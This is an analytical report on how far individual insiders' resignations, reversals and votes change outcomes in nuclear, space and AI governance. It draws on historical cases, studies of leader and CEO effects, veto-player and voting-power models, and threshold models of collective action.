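# Individual defections and reversals in high-stakes technology governance

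## What counts as a turning point, and how to tell whether one person caused it

A small number of people in a government, a company or a scientific body usually decide whether to build, test, launch or release a technology that could do great harm, such as a nuclear weapon or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some of them break with their own side, and others change their minds. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build an atomic bomb, in late 1944, and the project went on without him. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, voted in November 2023 to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Altman had his job back within a week of the vote.

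Historians and journalists often attribute the outcome of such disputes to one person's choice. They are probably right in some cases, but the claim is harder to establish than it looks. Anyone who relies on a conscientious insider as a safeguard needs to know how often such a person has changed the outcome.

### Insiders, defections and reversals

An insider is someone with a vote, an office, expert standing or inside knowledge in the organisation that makes the decision. Insiders defect when they break with their own side, as Rotblat did, whether by leaving, leaking, refusing to cooperate or speaking against it. They reverse when they change their position on a decision while still in their role. Sutskever's change was a reversal because he still had his board seat when he signed the letter.

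Ordinary disagreement is neither defection nor reversal. A committee member who argues against a weapon, loses the vote and goes back to work has done her job. She defects if she instead refuses the work or takes her argument to the newspapers, and she reverses only if she had earlier supported the weapon. Disagreement and defection are harder to tell apart in organisations that let their members dissent in public, because a critical speech there breaks no rule.

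Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Voice means objecting in the hope of changing what the organisation does. Loyalty, in Hirschman's account, makes people less likely to leave and so gives voice more time to work. An insider who leaves attracts notice but gives up the vote and the access that made the objection count. An insider who stays keeps both, but colleagues may get used to the objection. Hirschman pointed to officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the Johnson administration and did not resign. Their objections became predictable, which made them easier to discount.

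A threat to resign can make an official's objection more effective. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told reporters he would leave the day the government told him he was not trusted, and the White House soon backed down. Shultz stayed in office, so he would not appear on a list of resignations.

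### Four tests

A person is pivotal if changing their choice, while everyone else's stays the same, would change the outcome. If a board of nine approves a launch by five votes to four, each of the five could have stopped it by voting no, so all five are pivotal. If the vote is six to three, no one is pivotal, however hard they argued, because switching any one vote would leave the result the same.

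Holding other people's actions fixed leaves out a good deal, since people respond to one another. The philosopher Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, considers a cause that affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate factor. We can ask what happens if that factor is held fixed or if it is allowed to change, and both questions are sound as long as we say which one we mean. If colleagues' actions are allowed to change, one resignation may set off a cascade, in which each person acts because enough others already have, or someone else may quietly take the place of the person who resigned.

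That second possibility is replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else would soon have done the same thing or filled the gap. In February 2025 several US prosecutors resigned rather than drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. One of them, Hagan Scotten, predicted in his resignation letter, quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, that his superiors would eventually find someone to file the motion, but wrote that "it was never going to be me." They had their motion within days. An organisation that needs only one willing person can often find one even when most people would refuse. Suppose it can ask twenty people, each of whom independently has a 90% chance of refusing. Its chance of finding at least one who is willing is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), whereas a single refusal would block the action if the rules required all twenty to agree.

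One test of a turning point is whether its effect lasted. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, uses the term "redirecting counterfactuals" for later events that would have returned history to its old course. Many accounts of the Vietnam War treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of American escalation. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars," meaning that if you miss one, another comes along. People may also restore the old course deliberately. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, growing Russian strength would by 1917 have forced Germany into a defensive strategy and made a world war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and probably gone to war to prevent it.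 People who lose a dispute because one insider changed sides have the same kind of reason to reopen it.

The last test is whether the change of mind was itself caused by the pressures it is said to have altered. Suppose a director switches her vote after most of the staff threaten to quit and the main investor threatens to withdraw. Her vote is pivotal, none of her colleagues would have moved that day, and the result holds for years. She passes three tests, but it would be odd to say that she decided the matter if the same threats would have moved nearly anyone in her seat. A common pressure is a force, such as money, loyalty or fear, that can move several supposedly independent decision-makers at once. Analysts who overlook a common pressure will credit its effect to the people it moved.

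### What makes a counterfactual credible

All four tests depend on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Nobody can observe what did not happen, and some historians have rejected such claims. The political scientist Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that they are unavoidable. Statisticians count degrees of freedom, the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. One crisis and one proposed cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, too few to support any causal claim. The researcher must either find more real cases that resemble the first, or imagine a case in which the cause is missing and argue about how it would have gone. How believable that argument is depends on general principles about how people behave and on historical facts about the case.

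One of Fearon's examples concerns a single leader's role in the 1964 military coup in Brazil. President João Goulart lost important allies by proposing major reforms, then united senior officers against him by treating a mutiny of sailors and junior officers leniently. Alfred Stepan, a scholar of the coup, argued that it might not have happened if Goulart had chosen differently. This argument relies on the fact that no coalition able to overthrow Goulart existed even twelve days after he announced the reforms, and on the principle that plotters hold back until they expect enough support. Fearon finds the argument good but incomplete, because Stepan did not trace the consequences of different choices far enough. If no civilian president could have governed through the stalemate in Brazilian politics, some of the blame shifts from Goulart's mistakes to deeper conditions.

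Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, gave six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments: a clear statement of cause and effect, logical consistency, as few changes to established history as possible, agreement with established theory, agreement with established statistics, and implications one can test elsewhere. Three rules matter most for judging the choice of a single insider.

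A useful counterfactual changes one small thing and specifies how it changes. Levy points out that "no assassination in 1914" could mean a missed shot, a shot that killed only the archduke's wife, or no attempt at all, and that Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to each. "Had she not resigned" is equally vague. She might have stayed because a colleague persuaded her or because the company gave in to her demands, and those are different scenarios. The best candidates for the change are choices the person nearly made. An option that someone rejected because its disadvantages plainly outweighed its advantages is a poor candidate, since the disadvantages would have to change as well.

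A counterfactual should keep everything else consistent with the change and with the known facts, a requirement the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. The standard example of a failure is the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate of how the American economy would have grown without railways. Fogel supposed that other technologies, including the motor car, would have developed in their place, but Jon Elster objected that the know-how for cars would have produced railways too. On Fearon's view, a critic can't refute a counterfactual just by saying "She could never have voted the other way." The critic has to show that a different vote would have required some other change, and that this other change would itself have affected the outcome. The invented director's case raises this difficulty, because imagining her holding firm may require imagining that the staff never made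 their threat.

Claims about what one person caused should not extend far past the event. If a chain has five steps that are each 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, the whole chain is only about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵). Following a long chain also means counting too many things as causes. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and Western history might have run differently. Yet nobody concludes that her nose caused the First World War, and Fearon's explanation is that its length made that war no more likely than countless other possible futures. For the same reason, whoever once hired the person who later cast a deciding vote should not be counted as a cause of the result.

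These rules make claims about individuals slightly easier to defend, though that doesn't make the claims true. Fearon expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for specific decisions than for large causes such as nationalism, because one can often imagine a different decision without changing everything around it. A few disputed ballots in Florida would have won Al Gore the 2000 election instead of George W. Bush. Yet Frank Harvey concluded, in a book-length analysis that Levy treats as a model of the method, that Gore as president would probably have invaded Iraq too.

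### The selection problem

Even careful study of each famous case can mislead if the cases are famous because a change followed. People remember resignations that came before a change of policy and mostly forget the rest. In a hypothetical set of 100 resignations in protest, 3 precede a change of policy, and the public remembers 20, including all 3. Someone who studied only the remembered cases would find that 15% preceded a change, when the rate across all 100 is 3%.

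| | Policy changed afterwards | No change | Total | Share with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered | 3 | 17 | 20 | 15% |
| Forgotten | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| All resignations | 3 | 97 | 100 | 3% |

Someone who judges from memory will conclude that 15 in 100 resignations succeed, when only 3 in 100 are followed by a change. Even 3 per cent may still be too high, because the resignation may not have caused the change that followed it. If 2 of the 3 changes would have happened anyway, resigning made the difference in 1 case in 100.

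The remedy is to count the unremarkable cases as well. Dowding and Kang (1998), in *Ministerial Resignations 1945-97*, did this for British ministers by collecting non-resignations alongside resignations. They studied why ministers resign, so finding out whether policy changed afterwards would require a further count. In the United States, *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, a tally by the watchdog group CREW, lists 72 officials who resigned publicly in the months after Donald Trump's second term began. They came from eight executive agencies and five independent ones, and most readers probably could not name ten of them. The tally also omits officials who left without making their reasons public.

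Some errors instead understate one person's influence. Shultz's threat to resign worked, so he had no need to carry it out, and a count of resignations would miss this success and any others like it. Hindsight can also hide a person's influence. People who know how a dispute ended rate that ending as more likely than they would have beforehand, which, as Levy notes, inclines them to see the past as bound to happen. A close call that one person tipped can therefore look inevitable a few years later. The net effect of all these errors is unclear, and it probably differs between a secret weapons programme and a company whose staff post their resignation letters online.

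There are three competing views of what decides the outcome in such cases. The first is that individuals do, and that the outcome would often have been different if someone else had held the post or the same person had thought differently. The second is that circumstances do, because rivalry, money and technical feasibility push whoever holds the post towards much the same result. The third is that an organisation's rules determine when one individual matters, because a lone dissenter can block a decision that requires unanimity but not one that requires only a majority.

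This report tests these views on the nuclear decisions taken between 1939 and 1983 and the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which are old enough to show whether an effect lasted. It also tests them on the OpenAI board crisis of 2023, the departures from AI companies up to December 2026, and two 2026 cases involving governments, where the disputes are partly unresolved.

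## Two opposed views: individuals decide, or circumstances do

Writers on these disputes mostly disagree about how often, and under what conditions, a different person in the same office would have changed the outcome. Few serious writers think that individuals always decide the outcome, or that circumstances always do.

*Do Leaders Matter?*, by the economists Jones and Olken (2005), describes the range of opinion in the old argument over whether individuals shape history. Thomas Carlyle saw history as largely the work of a few great individuals. Leo Tolstoy thought historians use famous leaders to justify, after the fact, events that no individual could influence. Karl Marx allowed leaders some choice, but only among options that history had already fixed. The sociologist Max Weber held a middle view, that a charismatic person could make a large difference where neither a bureaucracy nor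 custom stood in the way.

### The case for individuals

The security scholars Byman and Pollack (2001) open their defence of the individual view, *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, with the death of Empress Elizabeth of Russia in January 1762. Prussia had almost lost a war against France, Austria and Russia, but Elizabeth's successor, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great. He made peace at once and called the Russian armies home. The case does well on the tests for a turning point. A small change could have produced a different outcome, since Elizabeth need only have lived a few weeks longer. The effect also lasted after Peter's wife, Catherine, overthrew him soon afterwards, as the armies fighting Prussia never regained their advantage.

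Byman and Pollack objected to their field's habit of explaining wars and alliances without mentioning who was in charge. Their main example is Adolf Hitler. Most Germans in the 1930s wanted to revise the peace treaty that followed the First World War, but Byman and Pollack argue that few wanted another major war, and that Britain and France would have conceded most of what ordinary nationalists asked for. Senior army commanders opposed the attack on France in 1940, and in 1941 the generals opposed invading the Soviet Union before Britain had given up. If this is right, Hitler's replaceability was low, because the people most likely to take his place would have stopped sooner.

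Byman and Pollack also propose that one person's preferences matter more when that person holds most of the power. A second condition is that the pressures on the decision conflict. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the Foreign Office urged the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, not to send a task force. Defence officials doubted that Britain could retake the islands, the Treasury worried about the cost, and the United States wanted a diplomatic settlement. Thatcher went to war anyway, and Byman and Pollack think that without her Britain might well have negotiated. They also expect individuals to matter more when old arrangements have broken down and one person can act faster than a parliament.

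People can also create the pressures that later seem to leave them no choice. Kaiser Wilhelm II decided to build a fleet that would threaten Britain's. A coalition of German industrialists and naval officers then formed around the programme, and it became hard for the government to back out of the rivalry with Britain. Someone who looked only at this later period would see a powerful lobby pushing the government, and would miss that the lobby existed because of one man's decision. This is probably the best argument for the individual side, since much of what the other side counts as circumstance may have started as somebody's choice.

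The weakness of Byman and Pollack's argument is its selection of cases. They say they picked "easy" ones, where the leader's influence is obvious, to generate hypotheses for others to test. Hitler and Napoleon are good evidence that one person can matter enormously, but they don't show how often a person in high office does. Both also had far more room to act than a physicist on an advisory committee.

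### The case for circumstances

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom Byman and Pollack chiefly criticise, looked for the causes of war in three places: the character of individuals, the internal organisation of states, and the lack of a government above states. He thought the last explained the most. No state can be certain what the others will do, so even a peaceful one has to arm itself and watch its rivals. Waltz compared states to firms in a market. A firm whose owner dislikes cutting costs must cut them anyway or lose customers to firms that do, and eventually the surviving firms behave alike, whatever their owners are like. On this view, a leader who gave up a decisive weapon would soon face heavy pressure to take it back, or be replaced by a successor who did.

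Waltz accepted that leaders influence what their states want, but thought rivalry limited how far they could act on it. Byman and Pollack reply that some states are content with their position and others are not, and that ambitious leaders have often risked their countries' security for other goals. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a reckless or over-trusting leader may eventually suffer for it, but a great deal can happen before then.

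The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar case about science. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In a 1961 paper, Merton argued that such simultaneous discoveries are the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person seem solitary only because others dropped their own work when that person published first. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. If Merton was right, a scientist who refuses to work on something dangerous delays it only until another scientist does the work. He still thought genius mattered, because a great scientist makes discoveries that would otherwise have taken many other people to make.

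Merton's evidence from simultaneous discoveries applies less well to weapons. A simultaneous discovery is good evidence of inevitability only if the discoverers worked independently, and weapons programmes watch one another closely. The United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other, but each was reacting to the other. Unlike a mathematical proof, a bomb also needs government funding.

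Rivalry and simultaneous discovery lead to the argument that stopping is useless because someone else will build the technology. AI companies reason this way too. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others who care less. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building highly capable general AI first. Both statements imply that even companies that use the argument think it matters who builds the technology first.

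The delay from one withdrawal depends on how many others are trying. If *k* equally good teams each finish at a random moment in the next ten years, independently of one another, the first will finish after 120 ÷ (*k* + 1) months on average.

| Teams at work | Average wait for the first finish | Average wait if one team withdraws | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 months | 60 months | 20 months |
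| 3 | 30 months | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 24 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 12 months | 1 month |

In this toy model the teams are equally good, so the leader's withdrawal has no more effect than any other team's, and the rest continue at the same speed. Real followers often copy the leader and would probably slow down without one, though they might also speed up by hiring the leader's staff. The claim that "someone else will do it" depends on numbers and timing, so anyone who makes it ought to say who would do it and how soon they would finish. A delay of 20 months could help a lot if other people used it to prepare.

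Another argument for circumstances is that organisations tend to select people who would make similar decisions. In *Leadership or luck?*, the political scientists Berry and Fowler (2021) mention Plato, who wanted a system of education and selection that would make any ruler replaceable by another who would decide in much the same way. A weapons laboratory or an AI company can produce a similar result without planning to. People who think the project is wrong mostly don't apply, those who come to think so tend to leave, and managers promote colleagues who want it to succeed. By the time someone holds a deciding vote, many of the people who would have voted differently have gone. If that person resigns, the organisation can replace them with a firmer believer. The argument is weaker about what people do after they are appointed, because they can still change their minds on the job.

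### Why a change of leader is hard to read

Jervis (2013), in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, explains that it is difficult to settle the matter by comparing one leader with the next, because two leaders hardly ever face the same situation. Presidents take office at different times, often because voters wanted a change. If policy then changes, the cause may be the new president or whatever made voters want a change. If policy stays the same, the new president may have had no choice or may have agreed with the old one.

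The political science site Good Authority borrows an image from Jervis to explain when individuals matter. If the room is on fire, everyone runs, and personality makes no difference. It makes little difference in routine decisions either, since any competent official would handle them the same way. Between those extremes, several options look reasonable, and different people will choose differently. This is in some tension with Byman and Pollack's expectation that individuals matter more during upheaval. Their influence probably depends on how many defensible options the upheaval leaves open, and the Falklands crisis left at least two.

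### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken avoided the problem of timing by studying leaders who died in office. A president's heart attack usually has nothing to do with the state of the economy, so the change of leader comes at a more or less random moment. They collected data on national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 had died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since killers may strike because a country is in trouble, and some other deaths for which the growth data were inadequate, which left 57 deaths from illness or accident. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

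Growth differs somewhat from one five-year period to the next even if leaders have no effect, so Jones and Olken tested whether the differences around the deaths were unusually large. Their variance, a measure of spread, was 31% higher than chance would produce. From this they estimated how much a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five in six, adds to growth. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and each period lasted five years, so the effect is √(0.31 × 6² ÷ 5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This assumes that successive leaders are unrelated in quality. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

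Average growth did not change after the deaths, because some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with false dates, five or six years before the real deaths, they found nothing unusual.

Jones and Olken found the effect only in autocracies, where it came to 2.1 points a year. It was even stronger where the autocrat had no political parties or legislature to deal with. They detected no effect in democracies, although that doesn't prove that none exists. They concluded that Weber had been closest to the truth, and their result also fits the view that rules determine when one person matters.

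Benjamin Disraeli said after Abraham Lincoln's murder that assassination "has never changed the history of the world." *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007; final version 2009) tested this claim by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed, since the difference is often luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. He left early to catch a train because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin.

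Jones and Olken found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison used the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon. Countries where the leader died and those where the leader survived were similar beforehand. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt, and there were signs of a difference ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The evidence on war was more mixed, as small conflicts intensified after successful attempts, while large ones may have ended sooner.

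The 13-point gap could mean that an autocrat's death makes democracy more likely or that a failed attempt provokes repression. Jones and Olken think the effect comes mostly from deaths, though they regard that part of the analysis as more speculative. Three-quarters of the attempts failed, and failures seem to have made democracy slightly less likely, so the average effect of an attempt was small. Whether the autocrat survived mattered a good deal, but an attacker who wanted democracy could not be confident of bringing it about.

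### How much of a leader's record is luck

Companies change leaders often and publish their results, so they ought to be a good place to look for evidence. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) trace research on the "CEO effect", the part of a company's performance that depends on its chief executive, to a 1972 study by the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor. It covered 167 large American companies over twenty years. They first worked out how much of the variation in results was associated with the year, the industry and the company, and then how much was associated with the chief executive. They attributed roughly 15% of the variation in profit margins and less than 10% of the variation in sales and earnings to chief executives. Because they considered the company first, if one person had kept a company profitable for the whole period, the credit would have gone to the company.

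Many later researchers reported large CEO effects, but Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that chance alone would produce much of what they had measured. If profits were set at random each year and each chief executive served five years, some would happen to have better years than others. Knowing who was in charge would then appear to explain about a fifth of the variation in profits. Fitza used data on the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015), and concluded that most of the performance credited to chief executives could be due to chance.

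Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied with a different statistical method, which gave a CEO effect of about 22% in real company data and only 0.1% in simulated data. This suggests that the method does not attribute the effects of chance to CEOs. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that the new method also fails under more realistic assumptions about how chance affects a firm.

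Luck often lasts more than a year, which makes the problem worse. One successful product can lift profits for a long time, and whoever is chief executive gets the credit. Berry and Fowler designed a test that allows for this. They measure how well the leader's identity explains an outcome, such as growth or wins. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, firm or team many times, keeping each term at its real length, and measure the fit after each shuffle. If leaders matter, the real order should fit better than nearly all the shuffled ones.

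| Leaders and outcome | Fit with real terms | Average fit with shuffled terms | Shuffles that fit better than the real terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 51% |
| Countries that switched | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 43% |
| US chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41% |
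| Professional American football coaches, wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |

The mayors' identities seem to explain 61% of the variation in employment, but made-up terms of office explain it just as well. Judging leaders by what happened during their terms can therefore be misleading.

For national leaders, Berry and Fowler estimate that about 24% of the variation in growth within countries is due to who is in charge, and that a leader one standard deviation above the average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year. These figures are inconsistent on the usual reading, because 24% of the variance would imply nearly 3 points. The 1.5-point estimate is safer to use because Jones and Olken reached almost the same number by a different method. The agreement also eases a worry about Jones and Olken's earlier study, that a leader's unexpected death can disrupt an economy whoever takes over.

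Berry and Fowler found little sign that chief executives matter. They tested nine outcomes at nearly 600 large American companies and found a clear effect only on cash holdings. They had more statistical power here than for national leaders, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain this. But they found that coaches made a clear difference in every sport they examined.

The job may still be important despite a null result of this kind. If voters or company boards choose carefully, the people who reach the top may all be about equally good, so swapping one for another would change little, even though a person picked at random might do terribly. Berry and Fowler offer this as one possible reason for their findings on democracies and chief executives. The contrast between autocracies and democracies is also uncertain. They note that the economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings, using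 a different method, found leader effects at least as large in democracies as in autocracies.

### Replacing a leader and changing a mind

These studies all compare one person with a successor. Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, changed his mind about Sam Altman while holding the same board seat. Such a reversal may have effects that a replacement would not. For example, an expert who comes to support a weapon she long opposed lends its supporters her reputation and deprives its opponents of their best witness, while a successor who had always favoured the weapon could not do either.

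The timing differs as well. Jones and Olken could use heart attacks because their timing is unrelated to economic growth. An insider's change of mind is usually closely related to the dispute in which it happens, so the same pressure may cause both the change of mind and the outcome. Jones and Olken left out assassinations for much the same reason.

Most of the research is about people at the top, but many insiders rank lower or share power with equals. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers, and found that the other managers affect performance, but less than chief executives do. They used the kind of method that Fitza had criticised, so the ranking is more believable than the size of the effects. Miller, in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, applied Berry and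 Fowler's test to the chief judges of American state supreme courts, who preside over colleagues with equal votes. Miller found no evidence that a chief judge's personal leadership affects how much the court's judges agree.

Economic growth is also a poor stand-in for a single decision. It results from thousands of choices over several years, whereas one vote may decide a dispute over a launch or a weapon. A leader with no measurable effect on growth could still have started or prevented a war. Jones and Olken looked for changes in conflict after leaders' natural and accidental deaths and found none, but they warned that wars are too rare for a sample of that size to settle the question.

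Average effects do not show which individuals mattered. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate individual national leaders' contributions to growth, but could distinguish few of them from chance. Using only a coach's first four seasons, Berry and Fowler could not show that any professional American football coach was better than average. An insider may reverse position only once in a career, which leaves no track record to analyse. The closest equivalent to Jones and Olken's natural experiment would be a dispute in which chance decided which insider took part, as when illness keeps a committee member away from a close vote or a duty roster determines which officer receives a warning.

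## A third view: the rules decide when one person counts

According to the third view, a person's weight in a decision comes from the rule for making it and from where everyone else stands. Courage and conviction affect only how people use that weight. A committee member's illness, for example, can change the result only if the vote is close, and how close it is depends partly on the rule. Five votes out of nine are enough to pass a motion on one board but not on another that requires six.

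### Who has to agree

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before existing policy can change. The US constitution makes the president, House and Senate veto players, while parties in European coalition governments become veto players by joining the coalition. Tsebelis expects policy to change less when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each group is more united. Adding veto players who all want the same thing makes little difference. Tsebelis (2002) recalls in *Veto Players* that James Madison noticed this about legislatures with two chambers, where the less alike the chambers are, the less likely they are to join in a harmful scheme.

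With many veto players, one change of mind can stop something more easily than it can start it. Suppose five officials must all approve a weapons test. If all five are in favour, any of them can prevent the test by switching to no. An official who switches from no to yes makes the test happen only if the other four already approve. With a single veto player, one change of mind is enough in either direction. This may help explain why Jones and Olken found that leaders mattered in autocracies.

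A veto preserves whatever happens by default when people fail to agree. Tsebelis thinks governments with many veto players therefore keep the budget deficits they already have, large in Italy and small in Switzerland or Germany, while some economists argue that such governments run up large deficits. Likewise, one supervisor who doubts a dangerous project can end it if the work stops each year unless every supervisor renews it. If the project instead continues until every supervisor agrees to stop, any one of them who supports it can keep it going.

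The person who writes the proposal can also have a lot of influence. Tsebelis calls someone who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers an agenda setter. The agenda setter can choose her favourite among the options that the veto players would accept, so she matters most when there are many such options and not at all when there are none.

Tsebelis compares institutions to shells because their results depend on who occupies them, not on the rules alone. The third view therefore accepts that individuals can matter, but it also predicts which ones will.

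### How often one vote decides

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a member's voting power by going through every way the other members could vote and counting how often that member's vote would change the result. He applied this to the board of Nassau County, New York, where members had different numbers of votes. In one version of the rules, six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it. The other three had 5 votes between them, which could never change the result, so by Banzhaf's measure their power was zero.

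The calculation is simpler when everyone has one vote. If a board of six, the size of OpenAI's in November 2023, needs four votes to act, a member is pivotal only when exactly three of the other five vote yes. Those five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and exactly three vote yes in 5! ÷ (3! × 2!) = 10 of them, or 31%.

If the rule requires all six members to agree, any member can block the motion. But a member's vote decides the outcome in only 1 of the 32 possible combinations of the other five votes, the one in which all five vote yes. In the other 31, somebody else blocks the motion. The figure is also 1 in 32 if any member can act alone, because her choice matters only when none of the others act.

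These counts treat every combination of votes as equally likely. The results change a lot if the other members lean one way. The table gives the chance that a member is pivotal when each of the other five independently votes yes with the probability shown.

| Rule on a board of six | Others 10% likely to say yes | Others 50% likely | Others 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four must agree | 0.8% | 31% | 7% |
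| All six must agree | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |
| Any one can act | 59% | 3% | 0.001% |

In an organisation where almost everyone wants to go ahead, a doubter changes the outcome 59% of the time with a veto and 7% of the time with an ordinary vote. A lone enthusiast also changes the outcome 59% of the time where almost everyone is opposed but anyone can go ahead.

### When anyone can act alone

Many dangerous acts need only one willing person. In the late 1970s, the few governments that knew how a hydrogen bomb works had all decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, so they worked it out and published it.

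*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to introduce a general problem. Suppose *N* people can each carry out an act that would do more harm than good. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the act to be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten people and a 5% chance of error, that is about 40%. If the act needed at least six of the ten to agree, the chance would be about 3 in a million.

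In this model, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, which is a problem even though nobody is selfish, reckless or biased on average. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The number of people able to act also affects how much credit or blame any one of them deserves. If one of the ten goes ahead, there is a 63% chance (0.95⁹) that none of the other nine would have. If 100 people could have acted, that chance falls to 0.6%, so the harmful act would almost certainly have happened without the person who committed it.

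The same arithmetic works against good projects when everyone has to agree. If each of ten people has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, someone will block a good project about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he remained dead.

Their remedy is for people to hold back when they could act alone. They should first ask why nobody else has acted, since others may have considered the same question and decided against it. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever the benefit seems positive. If four people could each act alone, each should wait until the apparent benefit is at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. A group that can communicate could also vote and accept the result. American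 microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

An obvious objection is that some of the most admired insiders acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public. They also accept that more restraint could make things worse where other pressures already discourage people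 from acting alone.

That last concession matters a good deal for insiders. A scientist may be rewarded for being the first to publish a dangerous result, so the case for restraint there is good. But an employee who exposes a hazard risks losing her job and her friends, so there are probably too few disclosures of this kind already.

### How one act sets off others

A vote counts everyone at once, but staff considering signing a protest letter or resigning can wait to see what their colleagues do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes such choices by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with little to lose might have a threshold of 0, and someone with a family and an insecure job might have one of 80.

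His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join in. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

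The effect of a change depends on where in the chain it occurs. If the person with threshold 50 needs one more person to join first, the riot stops at 50 people. If the person with threshold 98 does, it stops at 98. Suppose a protest succeeds once 60 people have joined. Hesitation by anyone with a threshold from 0 to 59 would then defeat it, while later joiners would not affect the result, however famous they are or however much they risk.

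Fame can matter earlier on. Granovetter considered what happens if people give more weight to their friends, and the same idea applies to an eminent colleague. Suppose everybody in the crowd that stalled at one rioter counts the first person's act as two. The two people with a threshold of 2 now join, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until the riot again reaches 100. A respected scientist who resigns first might likewise set off further resignations where a junior colleague would not.

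These examples depend on neatly arranged thresholds, but Granovetter found similar jumps with more ordinary distributions. He modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation. As it increased towards 12.2, the number of rioters rose slowly to about 6. Just past that point, the number jumped to nearly 100, though the average threshold had not changed.

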